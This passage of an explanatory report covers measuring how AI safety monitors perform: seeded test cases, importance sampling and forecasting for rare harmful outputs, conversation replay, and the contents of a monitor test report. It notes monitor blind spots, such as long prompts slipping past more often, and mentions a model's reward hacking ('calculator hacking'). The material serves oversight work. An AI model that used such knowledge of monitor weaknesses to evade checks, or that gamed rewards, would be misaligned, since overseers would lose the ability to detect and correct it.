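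The projections also made officers look better than they were, since officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. One reason is that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that the threat was poorly aligned with the other items in about one image in six. Their experiment with 83 officers suggested that this made threats easier to find. They estimate that without the flaw, officers at the airport that supplied the images would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, so seeded cases can still help compare reviewers or track changes, even if they overstate how many real dangers people catch.

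The airport's software did not provide usable data on false alarms. An operator of an AI monitor should therefore also seed harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who blocks everything will appear perfect. Seeded cases should enter by the same route as real ones, but they should not lead to account suspensions or be included in incident counts. Since reviewers may learn to recognise seeded cases, the operator also needs occasional covert tests that the software does not announce. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it added nothing.

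A service that seeds 100 harmful cases a day would accumulate 3,000 in a month. If the monitor catches them all and each case is a distinct scenario, the results would support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

The number of misses in service depends on both the monitor's miss rate and how often the model does something dangerous. A dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies may not appear in a test of several thousand. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

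Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities through importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of [h × p(original) / p(unsafe)].

Here h is 1 if another model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, and the two probabilities are how likely the original and unsafe models are to give that answer. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each of those 250 was 5,000 times more likely under that model than under the original. The estimate is (250/500)/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

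The method requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judging model carry over into the estimate. Results for one wording also don't reliably predict results for others. When a model reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Reworded versions of a scenario are therefore useful for measuring sensitivity to wording, though they are a poor substitute for new scenarios.

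An operator could extend this method to the monitor by counting only harmful answers that the monitor also misses. The judge would have to be independent of the monitor, because a judge with the same blind spots would label the missed answers harmless.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested rarer events, down to one in a billion. They trained the altered model instead of adjusting its activity. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the same compute, in the settings where they could best verify it. Their models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They sample partial answers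 from it and periodically shift effort towards those that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

#### Forecasting the worst query

A developer also needs to know about queries that users have not made yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a given dangerous behaviour, then fits a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extends it to a larger number of queries. On this curve, the logarithm of the risk shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

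For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same ratio to each further tenfold increase in queries gives a forecast of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

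Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. Their forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. However, both sets of queries came from the same source. A new jailbreak is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast tends to be too low when real use includes such inputs.

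#### Replaying past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that a grading model labelled as misbehaviour to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release. Across several releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate that the same grader later found in real traffic.

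The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

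*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. By the 3/n bound, if 100,000 replayed conversations contain no example of a behaviour, its true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which is 300 cases a day in a service with ten million daily exchanges. Replay is best for fairly common misbehaviour, while importance sampling can reach rarer answers to questions the tester already has.

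The cost rule depends on the base rate, so the operator should calculate the trip threshold for the range of rates that such forecasts leave plausible, not only for the best estimate.

### What a test report should state

A test report should state the threshold, both error rates with their intervals, the test population and the date of the last end-to-end test. A report for a hypothetical monitor might contain these entries:

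| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitor and threshold | Version 12, trips at scores above 0.83 |
| False positives, ordinary traffic | 52 of 100,000, or 0.052% (95% interval 0.039–0.068%) |
| False positives, toxicology questions | 41 of 1,000, or 4.1% (3.0–5.5%) |
| Misses, known types of attack | 12 of 400, or 3.0% (1.6–5.2%) |
| Misses, prompts over 100,000 tokens | 9 of 100, or 9.0% (4.2–16.4%) |
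| Test population | Random harmless traffic from November, and one attack from each of 500 scenarios written by outside testers |
| Response to a missing score | Retry once, then block |
| Last end-to-end test | December 1, 2026, with 200 of 200 harmful requests stopped, the slowest in 1.4 seconds |

The intervals show readers how imprecise a small test is. Sandoval and Topcu, for instance, report that their alarm sounded falsely in 14 of 90 streams of normal traffic. That is a rate of 15.6%, but the 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 24.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be nearly a quarter.

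Every figure in the report should come from the same version and threshold. Otherwise, a developer could publish a low miss rate from a sensitive setting alongside a low false positive rate from a looser one. Common definitions, like those in NERC's misoperation reports, would also let readers compare developers.

Publishing everything could help attackers, who would learn from the example that long prompts get through three times as often as ordinary attacks. A developer could reasonably give such details only to an outside auditor until it has fixed the weakness, while publishing the overall rates, the size of the test and the date. Withholding the false positive rates is harder to justify, because they would help attackers little and users need them to judge whether they can rely on the service.
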